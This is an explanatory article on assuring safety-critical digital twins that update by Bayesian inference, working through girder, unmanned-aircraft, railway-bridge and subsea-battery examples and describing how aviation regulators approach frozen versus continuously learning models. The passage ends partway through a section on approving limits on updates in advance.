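# Assuring safety-critical digital twins that update continuously by Bayesian inference

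## How a digital twin updates its beliefs, and what assuring it means

A digital twin is a computational model of one physical asset, such as an aircraft wing, a bridge or a sector of airspace, and it changes as data from the asset arrive. Unlike a design model, which describes every wing built to the same drawings, a digital twin describes the wing on one aircraft, including its manufacturing quirks and any damage since. The term came out of technology planning at NASA around 2010, and much of the early work dealt with the condition of airframes and aircraft engines. Engineers have since applied the idea to manufacturing, railways and cities.

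There is no generally agreed definition of a digital twin, but two official ones cover most of what matters for safety. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, takes in data from that system over time, can predict, and informs decisions. The report also stresses that information must flow from the system to the model and back.

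The UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) is stricter. Each twin must belong to a single known entity and come with a list of assumptions and a validation envelope, the range of conditions within which it is known to hold. If the asset unexpectedly leaves that range, someone must reassess the twin at once. The twin must also match the asset to a known tolerance and without statistical bias. Its estimate is a probability distribution, which should centre on the true value or, where that is too demanding, at least contain it within a stated percentile. The definition therefore already includes much of what a safety assessor would want to establish, and it excludes any model whose distributions regularly miss the true value.

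Many useful models of assets are not digital twins. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorted published work by how closely the model and object are integrated, using categories that are still in use. A digital model exchanges no data automatically with the object; *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's computer-aided design file. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back, like the speed and mileage display on a modern dashboard. With a digital twin, changes in the model also change the object. Kritzinger and Karner found many models and shadows in the literature but few twins.

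Writers disagree about whether the return path has to be automatic. The strict definition in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* requires it to be. The National Academies committee allows a person to complete it, and *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) requires automation for control applications but accepts manual action for maintenance, provided the work is done in time. The looser definition suits safety better because an overoptimistic estimate of a crack does the same harm whether software or a maintenance planner acts on it.

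A twin is safety-critical when an error in its output could lead, through some decision, to injury, death or the loss of the asset. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Airframe Digital Twin programme uses simulations to advise operators which maintenance to perform on an individual aircraft and when. Its first goal was to balance the risk of catastrophic failure against time lost on the ground. The National Academies committee saw significant gaps to close before the Department of Defense could adopt it. A twin can also act directly. One built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an unmanned aircraft, described below, estimates wing damage in flight and instructs the aircraft to turn more or less sharply.

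The UK definition limits how far an asset may depend on a twin of either sort. The asset must stay safe without a continuous connection, so a twin may inform a control system but may not be an integral part of it. This requirement addresses the risk of a twin going offline, but not the risk of a twin staying online and being wrong.

### Bayes' rule, one reading at a time

Let *x* stand for something unknown about the asset and *y* for a piece of data. Before the data arrive, the twin holds a probability distribution over *x*, the prior *p*(*x*). It also needs a likelihood, *p*(*y* | *x*), which gives the chance of seeing *y* if *x* were the true value and which amounts to a model of the sensor. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over *x* once the data are in:

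$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Take a bridge girder that has lost some of its stiffness. The twin's prior for the loss is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A sensor then gives a reading of 16%, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 3. With normal distributions on both sides, Bayes' rule reduces to a little arithmetic. The gain is the fraction of the gap between reading and prior mean by which the estimate moves:

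$$K = \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2} = \frac{16}{25} = 0.64$$

$$\text{posterior mean} = 10 + 0.64 \times (16 - 10) = 13.84$$

$$\text{posterior standard deviation} = \sqrt{(1 - 0.64) \times 16} = 2.4$$

The sensor is somewhat more precise than the prior, so the estimate moves more than halfway towards the reading, from 10% to 13.84%, and the spread shrinks from 4 to 2.4.

The formula for the new standard deviation does not include the reading, which matters a good deal for safety. If the sensor had shown 40%, the mean would have jumped to 29.2%, but the standard deviation would still have been 2.4. The prior and the noise have a combined standard deviation of 5, so a reading of 40% is six standard deviations from the prior mean, and an engineer would suspect the sensor or the model. The figure of 2.4 is right if the prior, the noise figure and the assumed bell curves are right, but the formula does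 not check any of them.

Assets also change between readings, so a twin alternates between two steps. It first predicts, using a model of how the asset evolves to carry the last posterior forward in time. Then it corrects, applying Bayes' rule to the new data with that prediction as the prior. Writing $x_t$ for the condition at time *t* and $y_{1:t}$ for all the data so far:

$$\text{predict:}\quad p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\,p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\,dx_{t-1}$$

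$$\text{correct:}\quad p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x_t)\,p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

Suppose the girder loses another percentage point of stiffness each month on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The prediction for next month has a mean of 14.84% and a standard deviation of 2.6, since the variances add (5.76 + 1 = 6.76). The gain for the next reading falls to 0.43, because the prior is tighter than it was at the start.

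The allowance for change has a larger effect than its size suggests. If the twin treated the loss as constant, ten readings from the same sensor would reduce the standard deviation to 0.9 and the next gain to 0.09. If the damage then jumped by ten points, the first reading afterwards would move the estimate by less than one point.

### State, parameters and structure

An update can change the twin's estimate of the asset's present state, the parameters of its model, or the structure of the model. For the girder, the state is the stiffness loss. The parameters include the growth rate of one point a month and the noise figure of 3. The structure includes the assumptions that there is a single damaged zone, that the loss grows steadily, and that sensor errors follow a bell curve.

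Updating the state is routine engineering, and the standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and navigation systems have used for decades. It extends both steps of the girder calculation to many quantities at once. In its basic linear form, the gains and standard deviations do not depend on the readings, so an engineer can work them all out before installing any sensors and can test the filter as a fixed calculation.

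Parameter updates are harder to assure. If the girder twin also revises the growth rate, a run of low readings, perhaps from a failing sensor, could lower it from 1 point a month to 0.5. Today's estimate may still look normal. But if the bridge owner plans to repair the girder at a 30% loss, the forecast time to repair would double from about 16 months to about 32. Any tests the developers ran on the twin's forecasts would have used the old rate.

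Errors in the model's structure are a more serious problem, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among possibilities the model already contains. A possibility with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data. If a crack opens in a part of the girder that the model treats as sound, the update will fit the readings as closely as it can with damage somewhere else. A person or an automatic procedure has to add the missing possibility, which the tests before deployment will not have covered.

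These distinctions are not strict. The National Academies committee points out that the state of one model may be a parameter in another, and that many twins track changing parameters much as a filter tracks a state. An engineer can add the growth rate to the list of unknowns and run one larger filter. So the order of difficulty depends less on the mathematics than on how much of the twin's later behaviour the earlier tests covered. Experience in aviation is consistent with this. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) found that gain-scheduled controllers, which switch between settings as flight conditions change, were in use, but he found no commercial deployment of controllers that keep learning in flight, and he blamed the certification process.

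### From one girder to a whole asset

A dynamic Bayesian network can represent an asset's many hidden quantities, its many sensors, and the decisions made about it in a single model. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for an uncertain quantity, each arrow stands for a dependence between two of them, and a table or formula gives the probability of each node's values given the nodes that point to it. A dynamic network repeats this pattern at every time step. It usually relies on the Markov assumption, under which the asset's condition at one step depends only on the condition and the action at the step before. Adding nodes for decisions, and for the reward or cost that follows from them, allows the network to be used for planning.

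Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, proposed such a network as a general mathematical description of digital twins. They separate the physical state, which nobody can observe in full, from the digital state, a short list of numbers chosen to capture what matters for the decisions in view. If $D_t$ is the digital state, $u_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_t$ the new data, the update is the familiar one:

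$$p(D_t \mid D_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, o_t) \propto p(o_t \mid D_t)\; p(D_t \mid D_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$$

The right-hand factor is the prediction, which the left-hand factor corrects. The only new feature is that the prediction depends on the action, because a hard turn strains a wing more than a gentle one.

Their example is a fixed-wing unmanned aircraft with custom wings of plywood ribs and carbon-fibre skin. The first stage was parameter fitting, the adjustment of parameters to match data, and it used real measurements. Engineers often call this calibration, but statisticians use that word for the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. The team detached the wings, mounted them upside down in a laboratory and measured their geometry. They placed masses of 250 grams to one kilogram near the tip and took eight measurements of the deflection. The prior for the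 stiffness of the carbon fibre allowed 5% either side of the design value; the posterior mean was 0.73% above it, with much less uncertainty. Finally, they pulled the tip down by 10 millimetres and let go, five times, to find how the wing vibrates and how quickly the vibration dies away.

After that the fitted parameters stayed fixed, and in flight the twin updated only the state. It used 24 strain gauges to track the loss of stiffness in two regions of the right wing, each at 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80%. The deterioration model gave each region a 5% chance of getting one level worse in a 2g turn (a load of twice the aircraft's weight) and a 10% chance in a 3g turn. A planning calculation before the mission produced the rule that the aircraft should fly the quicker 3g turns until the loss in the first region reached 60%, then change to 2g turns.

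Kapteyn and colleagues simulated the whole flight, including the damage and the strain readings. The twin tracked damage in the first region closely but stayed rather uncertain about the second, where the gauges were less informative. It switched to gentler turns within two time steps of when the true damage made them necessary.

An example shows how such a lag can arise. Suppose the twin is certain that the first region has a loss of 40%, and the aircraft flies a 3g turn. The twin then predicts a 90% probability of no change and a 10% probability that the loss is now 60%. If the strain readings are nine times more likely under a loss of 60% than under 40%, the probability of the worse condition rises to only 50%. It takes a second set of equally strong readings to raise it above 90%. A prior that makes damage rare protects against false alarms but slows the response to real damage.

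In the demonstration, the team deliberately made the true damage evolve differently from the twin's model of it, and gave the simulated gauges more noise than the twin assumed (a standard deviation of 150 microstrain against 125). The updating coped with both errors. But the simulated readings came from the twin's own structural model, with the carbon-fibre stiffness set to the fitted mean, so the test could not show how the twin would perform if that model misrepresented a damaged wing. The paper lists this gap among its limitations as model discrepancy, the difference between asset and model that remains even with the best parameters.

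The second example is a railway bridge at Hörnefors in Sweden, a concrete frame with a span of 15.7 metres. *A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures* (Torzoni, Tezzele and colleagues, 2023) adapts the same network to this bridge. Damage can occur in any of six regions at any of six levels of severity, which together with the undamaged condition makes 37 possible states. Each time a train crosses, ten sensors record the bridge's movement, and neural networks trained beforehand estimate from the recordings where the damage is and how severe it is. On test data, the networks identified the correct state 91.39% of the time. Most of the errors confused neighbouring levels of severity in the same region.

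To account for those mistakes, the team tabulated how often the networks reported each state when each state was the true one. The twin uses this table, the confusion matrix, as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A report of "region 5, level 3" thus shifts some probability to levels 2 and 4 as well, in proportion to past errors. The twin's confidence on the real bridge therefore depends on error rates from simulated recordings.

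The twin then chooses among normal operation, a restriction to trains of less than 18 tonnes per axle, and a full repair. The planning calculation produced a rule to run normally up to a stiffness loss of about 35%, restrict traffic beyond that, and repair at 65%. In a simulated run of 60 steps, the estimate lagged the true damage by at most two steps, which Torzoni and colleagues attribute to the influence of the prior. The bridge is real, and its dimensions and materials come from earlier research, but all the recordings used for training and testing were synthetic.

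In this version the rates of deterioration stayed fixed, as they did for the aircraft. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) lets the twin revise these rates, so it updates parameters as well as the state. For each action, the damage level may change by zero, one or two steps, and the twin uses a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) whose settings behave like a tally of past cases. For the action of doing nothing, the tally starts at 10 cases of no change, 7 of one step and 4 of two steps, so the average probability of a one-step deterioration is 7/21, or 0.33. If ten more crossings add three cases of no change, five of one step and two of two steps, the tally becomes 13, 12 and 6, and the average probability rises to 12/31, or 0.39. The twin then recomputes its maintenance plan with the new rates.

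Varetti and colleagues ran this twin and a version with fixed rates through 100 simulated lifetimes of 60 steps each. The score gave full credit for normal traffic and less for restricted traffic, and deducted points for repairs and damage. The adaptive twin scored 17% higher on average, and the bridge never reached the damage level representing collapse with either version. The two versions tracked damage with nearly the same accuracy (93.6% against 93.15%), as expected, since both read the sensors in the same way.

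The result is weaker evidence about safety than the 17% suggests. Neither side had any failures, so the gain comes from better-timed maintenance, and a hundred runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3% per lifetime. The starting tallies for deterioration were also favourable. They imply average probabilities of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19 for zero, one and two steps, while the process that generated the damage used about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18, plus a small extra loss at each step. The tally for minor repairs began much further from the truth. However, the paper's best argument for letting the rates change is its finding that a fixed policy can lead to collapse when the prior is badly off.

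The bridge example also shows how an error in the estimated state can cause errors in the parameters. The twin cannot observe the true damage, so it uses its best estimate both to plan and to count changes in damage level. When the networks mistake one level for the next, the twin may count a deterioration that never happened. The twin also assumes the same step probabilities at every level of damage, and more counting will not correct that assumption. If a badly damaged bridge deteriorates faster than a sound one, the twin can only learn an average of the two rates. Varetti and colleagues defend the pooling by arguing that data are often too few to estimate separate rates. They leave abrupt changes in the rate of deterioration, and methods for forgetting old data, to future work.

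### What it means to assure a twin

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements, along with the work that produces this confidence. Much of that work is verification and validation. To verify the girder twin, an engineer checks that the code calculates the update correctly. Given a prior with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and a reading of 16 with a noise standard deviation of 3, it should return a mean of 13.84 and a standard deviation of 2.4. To validate the twin, the engineer checks whether the girder really has lost about 14% of its stiffness, for example with a load test, and whether an error of the size observed would matter for the twin's intended use. A twin can pass verification but fail validation. Validation is always for a particular purpose, so a twin good enough to schedule inspections may be far from good enough to set a speed limit.

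For an ordinary simulation, both kinds of check can largely be finished before use. The National Academies committee concluded that for digital twins they must continue throughout service, because the asset, the sensors, the models and the decisions all change, and the asset may reach conditions far from any covered by the original tests. The committee also acknowledged that building in such checks will almost certainly slow progress. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that methods for testing a model in real time after an update are scarce.

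Certification is a legal act. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (Cofer, 2012), a talk on aviation software, defines it as the regulatory authority's recognition that a product, service, organisation or person complies with the requirements. In aircraft certification, the authority first accepts a design as adequately safe, which is called type certification. Each product must then conform to that design.

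An assurance case is an argument that breaks a claim about the system into smaller claims and links each one to evidence, with the assumptions stated. For the girder, the top claim might be that no train at full load will cross once the stiffness loss exceeds 30%. The claims below it would cover the accuracy of the estimate and the speed of the response, and they would rest partly on the assumption that the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 3. This assumption needs to be stated because the estimate depends on it. If the sensor ages and its noise doubles to 6, the correct gain for the same reading is 0.31, the posterior mean 11.8% and the standard deviation 3.3, but the twin still reports a mean of 13.84% and a standard deviation of 2.4.

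The practice of assuring digital twins is still new. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a twin for training and testing AI agents in air traffic control. The paper found no comprehensive framework for assuring digital twins in that industry, and no consensus on whether to assure the twin and the agents separately or together. The assurance case for that twin covers only accuracy and fidelity, as groundwork for the safety argument that operational use would require.

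Approval applies to a fixed item, but a continuously updating twin changes in service. A type certificate covers a design, and a test report describes the code and parameters present on the day of the test. The adaptive bridge twin enters service with a tally of 10, 7 and 4. Sixty steps later, its tally, deterioration model and maintenance plan have all changed, and nobody could have tested this version beforehand because the data that shaped it had not yet arrived. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification from a snapshot before deployment as a poor match for systems that change in service. If the operator lets the twin keep updating, the approved version is no longer the one in use. Freezing the twin keeps the approval accurate, but the model gradually stops fitting the asset as the asset wears.

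## The case for approving fixed versions only

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have so far preferred a frozen twin, even though it slowly stops fitting its asset, to an approved twin that keeps changing. Under their approach, the developer fixes the twin as an identified version, tests it and obtains approval. Each revision goes through assurance again before anyone relies on it.

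Fixing a version means fixing its code, model structure and parameters, including the noise figures. The twin can still use sensor data to update its estimate of the asset's state, as the unmanned aircraft's twin did in flight. The approach rules out twins that revise their own parameters, such as the adaptive twin of the Hörnefors bridge.

### From hazard analysis to change control

The strongest argument for approving only fixed versions is that industrial safety practice already depends on them. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic and programmable systems perform. Aviation has its own documents, but the sequence of work is much the same. Suppose the girder twin from the previous section is to tell signallers to stop heavy trains when the girder has lost 30% of its stiffness.

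Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they identify how the system could hurt someone and the possible causes. For example, an ageing sensor or a growth rate set too low could make the twin overstate a girder's strength, and a heavy train could then cross it.

The severity of the outcome then determines how strong the evidence must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, level 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, level 2 one in a hundred, and so on to one in ten thousand at level 4. In aviation, a safety assessment under the industry documents ARP4754A and ARP4761 gives each item a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The level sets how rigorous the development work must be, which for software is easier to check than a failure rate.

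Next come the requirements, for the whole system and then for its parts. One requirement on the girder twin might be that, after a sudden jump in damage, the estimate makes up at least three-quarters of the gap within five readings. Engineers verify this by calculation and test. With the figures used earlier (sensor noise of 3 points, and monthly damage that varies with a standard deviation of 1 point), the filter's gain settles at 0.28. Each reading leaves 72% of the gap, so five readings make up

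$$1 - 0.72^5 \approx 0.81$$

and the filter passes. Validation, for example by a load test on the girder itself, is a separate step.

This process depends on change control. A configuration record identifies the code, the parameter file and the tests that this exact combination passed. When someone proposes a change, engineers work out which requirements it could affect, then repeat the work from the earliest affected step.

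If the twin can revise its own parameters, a few quiet months could halve its standard deviation for monthly change in damage, from the 1 point its developers assumed to 0.5. The gain would then settle at 0.15 instead of 0.28, and the twin's estimate would cover only about 56% of a jump after five readings. The twin would fail a requirement that it passed before it entered service, although nobody had changed the code or made a mistake. The test report on file would apply only to the twin with its original parameters.

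A fixed version also makes accidents easier to investigate. Investigators who have the version and the sensor log can reproduce every output. If the twin updates its parameters continuously, they must also reconstruct every update up to the accident.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers functions that adapt in service only briefly, and it discourages them. Its part on software rates two related techniques as not recommended from safety integrity level 2 upwards: using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and reconfiguring software while it runs. Neither is Bayesian updating, so an assessor has to argue by analogy. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a companion technical report on AI and functional safety, followed in 2024, but as a technical report it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

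### Learned and learning systems in US policy

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides AI into learned and learning systems in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. A learned system is static in operation, because the designer trains it offline and assures the result before use. The designer may collect data in service, retrain the system and release an update, but every new version has to go through safety assurance. A learning system keeps changing in operation. The FAA writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version" of such a system, and that the assurance strategy has to address the learning itself.

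The FAA distinguishes learned from learning systems by whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control or adapts in its operating environment. By that test, a twin that updates only its state estimate is a learned system, if it counts as AI at all, because its update rule never changes. A twin that revises its own parameters looks much more like a learning system, even if it uses an ordinary filter that estimates more unknowns.

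The FAA thinks assurance for learning systems could be built into the operating environment or made part of the learning process. It warns that a system could degrade as it adapts, or learn something anomalous or inaccurate, and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. These are ideas for research, and the FAA gives assurance methods for learning systems a lower priority and wants more research before focused work begins. In 2024 it expected the subject to stay at what it calls the discovery level until after July 2027. For highly critical learned systems, it thought harmonised methods might be possible in three to five years.

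The FAA calls the roadmap a living document and planned to revise it, so its priorities may have shifted since 2024. However, its published schedule shows little sign of a shift towards learning systems. The dated milestones run to the middle of 2026, and none concerns assuring a system that learns in service. One milestone does involve digital twins, but only to evaluate, by the end of 2025, whether a twin could monitor the performance of an AI system in operation.

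The FAA still sees value in adaptation. It observes that many maintenance concepts already use a digital twin and call for preventive work when the real component deviates from it, and that AI could make this comparison more thorough, particularly if the system can learn over time. The obstacle is that there is no accepted method for showing that such a system stays safe, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be unsafe.

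Freezing a system does not solve every assurance problem. In conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each to the design. The FAA acknowledges that training breaks those links, since nobody can trace thousands of network weights to a requirement. It also acknowledges that existing software guidance is inadequate even for learned systems, which are frozen after training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the same point about DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, whose requirements tracing assumes deterministic behaviour.

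A simpler Bayesian twin is easier to check than a neural network because its parameters usually have a physical meaning. An engineer can judge, for example, whether carbon fibre could plausibly be 0.73% stiffer than its design value. This advantage shrinks when the twin contains trained neural networks, as the Hörnefors bridge twin does.

### What the European texts cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, but not online learning, in which the model continues to change in use. EASA expects to turn the paper's objectives into rules, and developers can already use the paper to prepare for approval.

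EASA restricts even frozen models. At first, it will accept no items that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B, and it will accept items that use unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data) only at level D. EASA explains that experience is limited and that some means of showing compliance at the highest levels do not yet exist.

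The concept paper applies to maintenance as well as flight. It covers systems that help schedule tasks for detecting unsafe conditions in time, so it could apply to a twin that advises on wing inspections. But Issue 02 deals only with machine learning. A twin built from a physical model and a Kalman filter might instead fall under the ordinary software rules, which offer no easier way to approve parameters that change after testing.

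EASA began to turn the guidance into regulation in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a framework for data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, that assist people or work alongside them. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide from the drone regulation website 120magl, reports that the scope excludes online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This account is secondary but consistent with Issue 02.

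In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds symbolic AI, advanced automation that may operate with no person present, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation. The addition of reinforcement learning does not show whether the new issue covers it, because a developer can run all the trials in a simulator and freeze the model before approval.

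None of this was final in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that month that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities the same month, EASA (2026) listed configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of AI assurance. It also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drifting data and falling performance after deployment. EASA therefore expects operators to watch for change in service, but the texts so far provide no route for approving a model that adapts to the change by itself.

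### Two twins for one subsea battery

An operator can keep a twin current without changing the approved evidence at every reading by running two copies of it. Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023), in *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*, worked out how an operator might do this for a seabed battery that powers an actuator to close a well's safety valve. The battery must hold enough energy to close the valve if surface power fails, and the designers aim for a life of 25 years or more because the site is hard to reach. Software called the battery management system monitors voltage, current and temperature, estimates the charge and health of the cells, and controls charging.

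Engineers use the twin, which represents the battery pack and the hardware around it, to test the management software. A test program selects a set of battery parameters, a fault such as a drifting sensor, and a communication problem such as lost data. It runs the software against the simulated battery and compares the result with the safety requirements. If the result violates a requirement, the program stops and returns the combination that caused the violation. If the result nearly violates one, the program adjusts the parameters to make a violation more likely and runs the test again. After enough tests without a violation, the engineers consider the software shown to be safe.

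Björklund and colleagues would place the twin in class T2 of IEC 61508, which covers offline tools that support testing and cannot themselves introduce an error into the software. A faulty T2 tool can still miss an existing error, so the twin's accuracy matters.

In service, the online twin receives the same inputs as the real battery, and the operator compares their responses. The difference between them will grow as the battery ages, and when it passes a threshold, someone updates the twin's parameters. The offline twin then uses the new parameters and runs with a replica of the management software, so engineers can test a software update on a simulated battery of about the right age before sending it to the seabed.

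DNV, a Norwegian certification company, recommends requalification and continuous assurance for digital twins. Björklund and colleagues, one of whom works at DNV, reply that this assumes the twin changes continuously, which a safety demonstration does not require. They prefer to update the twin at set intervals or after particular events.

However, their proposal exempts changes to parameters, like-for-like replacement of hardware, and tuning of the software's estimators from requalification. It requires requalification when a change introduces behaviour that the twin could not previously represent. For example, replacing a worn cell-balancing circuit with a similar one needs no requalification, but replacing it with an active balancing circuit does, because the new circuit moves charge between cells while the old one only discharged the fuller ones. A new algorithm for detecting short circuits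 also needs requalification if the twin cannot simulate a short circuit.

The exemption for parameters rests on what the original tests covered. Suppose engineers tested the management software on simulated batteries with anything from 100% down to 70% of their original capacity. If the online twin later estimates the real battery's capacity at 85%, the software has already passed at that value. If the estimate falls to 65%, the argument fails because the tests didn't cover that value. Within the tested range, the evidence holds even if the twin mistakes higher internal resistance for faster loss of capacity as the cause of a low voltage, or the reverse, provided the software is safe in both cases.

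This reasoning works well for a twin that tests other software, since the engineers can run it over a range of possible batteries, but much less well for a twin whose current estimate drives a decision. If the operator uses the online twin to decide when to replace the battery, testing the twin at every capacity from 70% to 100% does not show that 85% is this battery's actual capacity. Similarly, in the earlier girder example, a growth rate of 0.5 points a month may be reasonable in general but dangerously wrong for that girder.

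Björklund and colleagues' proposal is looser than the FAA's policy, under which each new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance. Advocates of fixed versions therefore still have to agree whether a new parameter value makes a new version. The proposal comes close to approving a range of changes in advance. It is untested, since their battery example was theoretical and they left a trial of the method to future work.

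### Replacing scheduled aircraft maintenance

Airlines carry out many inspections and replacements at set intervals, whatever the condition of the particular aircraft. A twin that could predict when a component will fail would let them do this work only when it is needed. *Digital Twin-based IVHM for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), by Norcaro, Cumbo and colleagues at the aircraft equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describes how far regulators allow this. IVHM stands for integrated vehicle health management, meaning systems that assess an aircraft's present and future condition.

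Since 2022, MSG-3, the industry procedure for drawing up maintenance schedules, has allowed health monitoring as an alternative to scheduled tasks. An analysis of each task determines whether monitoring can replace it, the airline must do both, or the scheduled task must stay unchanged. But the option excludes tasks that concern safety and tasks imposed by aircraft certification. The regulator must also certify the monitoring equipment on the aircraft. Norcaro and colleagues report that the industry is working with regulators to extend the option to safety-critical systems by 2030.

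They attribute the restriction to uncertainty in the physical system and in the predictions, and to the lack of suitable assurance criteria. There are established guidelines for accrediting simulations as evidence, but engineers have applied them mainly to aircraft structures and physics-based models. Guidance on monitoring helicopter vibration might carry over in part. For a twin that combines a physical model with machine learning, the main challenge is to show that it is fit for its particular purpose. Norcaro and colleagues propose a process for doing this but have not yet validated it in an industrial setting.

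A shortage of failures makes any such criterion hard to meet. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a twin misses fewer than one in a thousand impending failures. Even if the twin caught every failure, the trial would need to include about 3,000 of them, because a twin that misses one in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. Norcaro and colleagues list the lack of reliable data from components run to failure among the main difficulties. For safety-critical parts, such data are scarce partly because airlines try to replace the parts well before they fail.

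A fixed version lets evidence accumulate. If a hundred aircraft use the same version, all their correct and incorrect predictions add to a single record. When each twin revises its own model, however, someone has to justify combining the records and may have to restart the count after an update. The advantage of a fixed version is still limited, because even fixed twins represent individual wings and engines. The combined record is therefore evidence about their common method and only indirectly about any one twin.

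### The asset ages and the version does not

The main objection to freezing is that an accurate twin becomes inaccurate even if nobody changes it. How much this matters depends on what the twin is for. Suppose corrosion raises the girder's true rate of loss from 1 point a month to 1.5, while the approved version still assumes 1. Each month's readings still move the state estimate towards the true value, but it settles, on average, about 1.3 points too low. That error is smaller than the twin's stated standard deviation of 1.6 points, and most operators could accept it.

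The forecast is much less accurate. When the true loss is 15%, the twin estimates it at about 13.7% and predicts that the girder will reach the 30% repair threshold in about 16 months, but at the true rate it will take 10. A frozen twin may therefore remain accurate enough for deciding which trains can cross today long after it has become too inaccurate for planning repairs.

Defenders of fixed versions reply that these can still be revised often, provided that each revision goes through assurance. Suppose the bridge owner collects data for a revision every three months and needs two months to test and approve it. If the rate of loss changes just after one collection, the owner will have a version based on later data within five months. In those five months the girder loses 7.5 points where the old version predicts 5, and the owner can allow for the 2.5-point difference by planning the repair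 at 27.5%. This margin is sufficient only if the loss does not exceed 1.5 points a month.

Continuous updating might not reveal the new rate much sooner. A year of monthly readings with sensor noise of 3 points gives the rate of loss only to within about 0.25 points a month (one standard deviation), even if the damage grows at a constant rate. When ageing is slow and data are sparse, collecting enough evidence may well take longer than getting a new version approved.

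Simulations of the Hörnefors bridge give some support to both sides. Freezing the deterioration rates raised costs without reducing safety, although badly wrong initial assumptions could lead to collapse. An owner who prefers fixed versions would therefore do well to revise the first one early, when the assumptions are least informed by data.

The case for periodic revision is weakest where the asset can change faster than anyone can approve a new version. If a bird strike changes how a wing responds to load, and the frozen model cannot represent that change, a revision three months later will not help the flight in progress. The operator then needs a safe fallback, such as gentler manoeuvres or an early landing, and a way to detect when the twin is outside the conditions for which it was approved.

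The other difficulty is the amount of work. The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each update limits how often a developer can release one, and it wants methods that take effort in proportion to the revision. Digital twins add to the work because each asset has its own. An airline that revised the twins of 200 aircraft every quarter would have 800 versions a year to assure. No authority could examine each of them as it examines a new design. The airline would have to automate most of the tests and keep expert review for unusual cases, and the authority would then be approving a procedure for making revisions as much as any single version.

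## The case for approving limits on updates in advance

When a twin is revised too often for an authority to examine each revision, the authority can approve limits on the revisions instead. The developer submits the first version of the twin with a plan that lists the changes that may be made later and the tests each change must pass. Updates that stay within the limits and pass the tests go into service without a new approval, and any others go back to the authority. Supporters of this approach agree with defenders of fixed versions that nobody should rely on an untested twin, but they think the testing can follow a procedure the authority has checked once.

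### What a plan contains

For the girder twin, a plan might let updates change only the rate of stiffness loss, leaving the model structure and the sensor noise figure fixed. The approved rate is 1 point a month, and the plan might allow anything from 0.8 to 3. It allows less room below the approved rate than above it because underestimating the rate delays a repair, while overestimating it mostly wastes money.

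The plan also has to specify what data an update needs. With sensor noise of 3 points, a rate fitted to three monthly readings has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points a month, so the twin would mostly be fitting noise. With twelve readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.25. An engineer would also want evidence that the sensor was working properly throughout.

The revised twin must then pass a test on readings that were not used to fit it. It might have to predict the next six readings to within a fixed error and again meet every requirement that the new rate could affect. The old version stays in use until the revised twin passes. With monthly readings, this test takes half a year, longer than the five-month revision cycle in the earlier example. A revision within limits approved in advance therefore still has to wait for new readings, even though it no longer has to wait for the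 authority.

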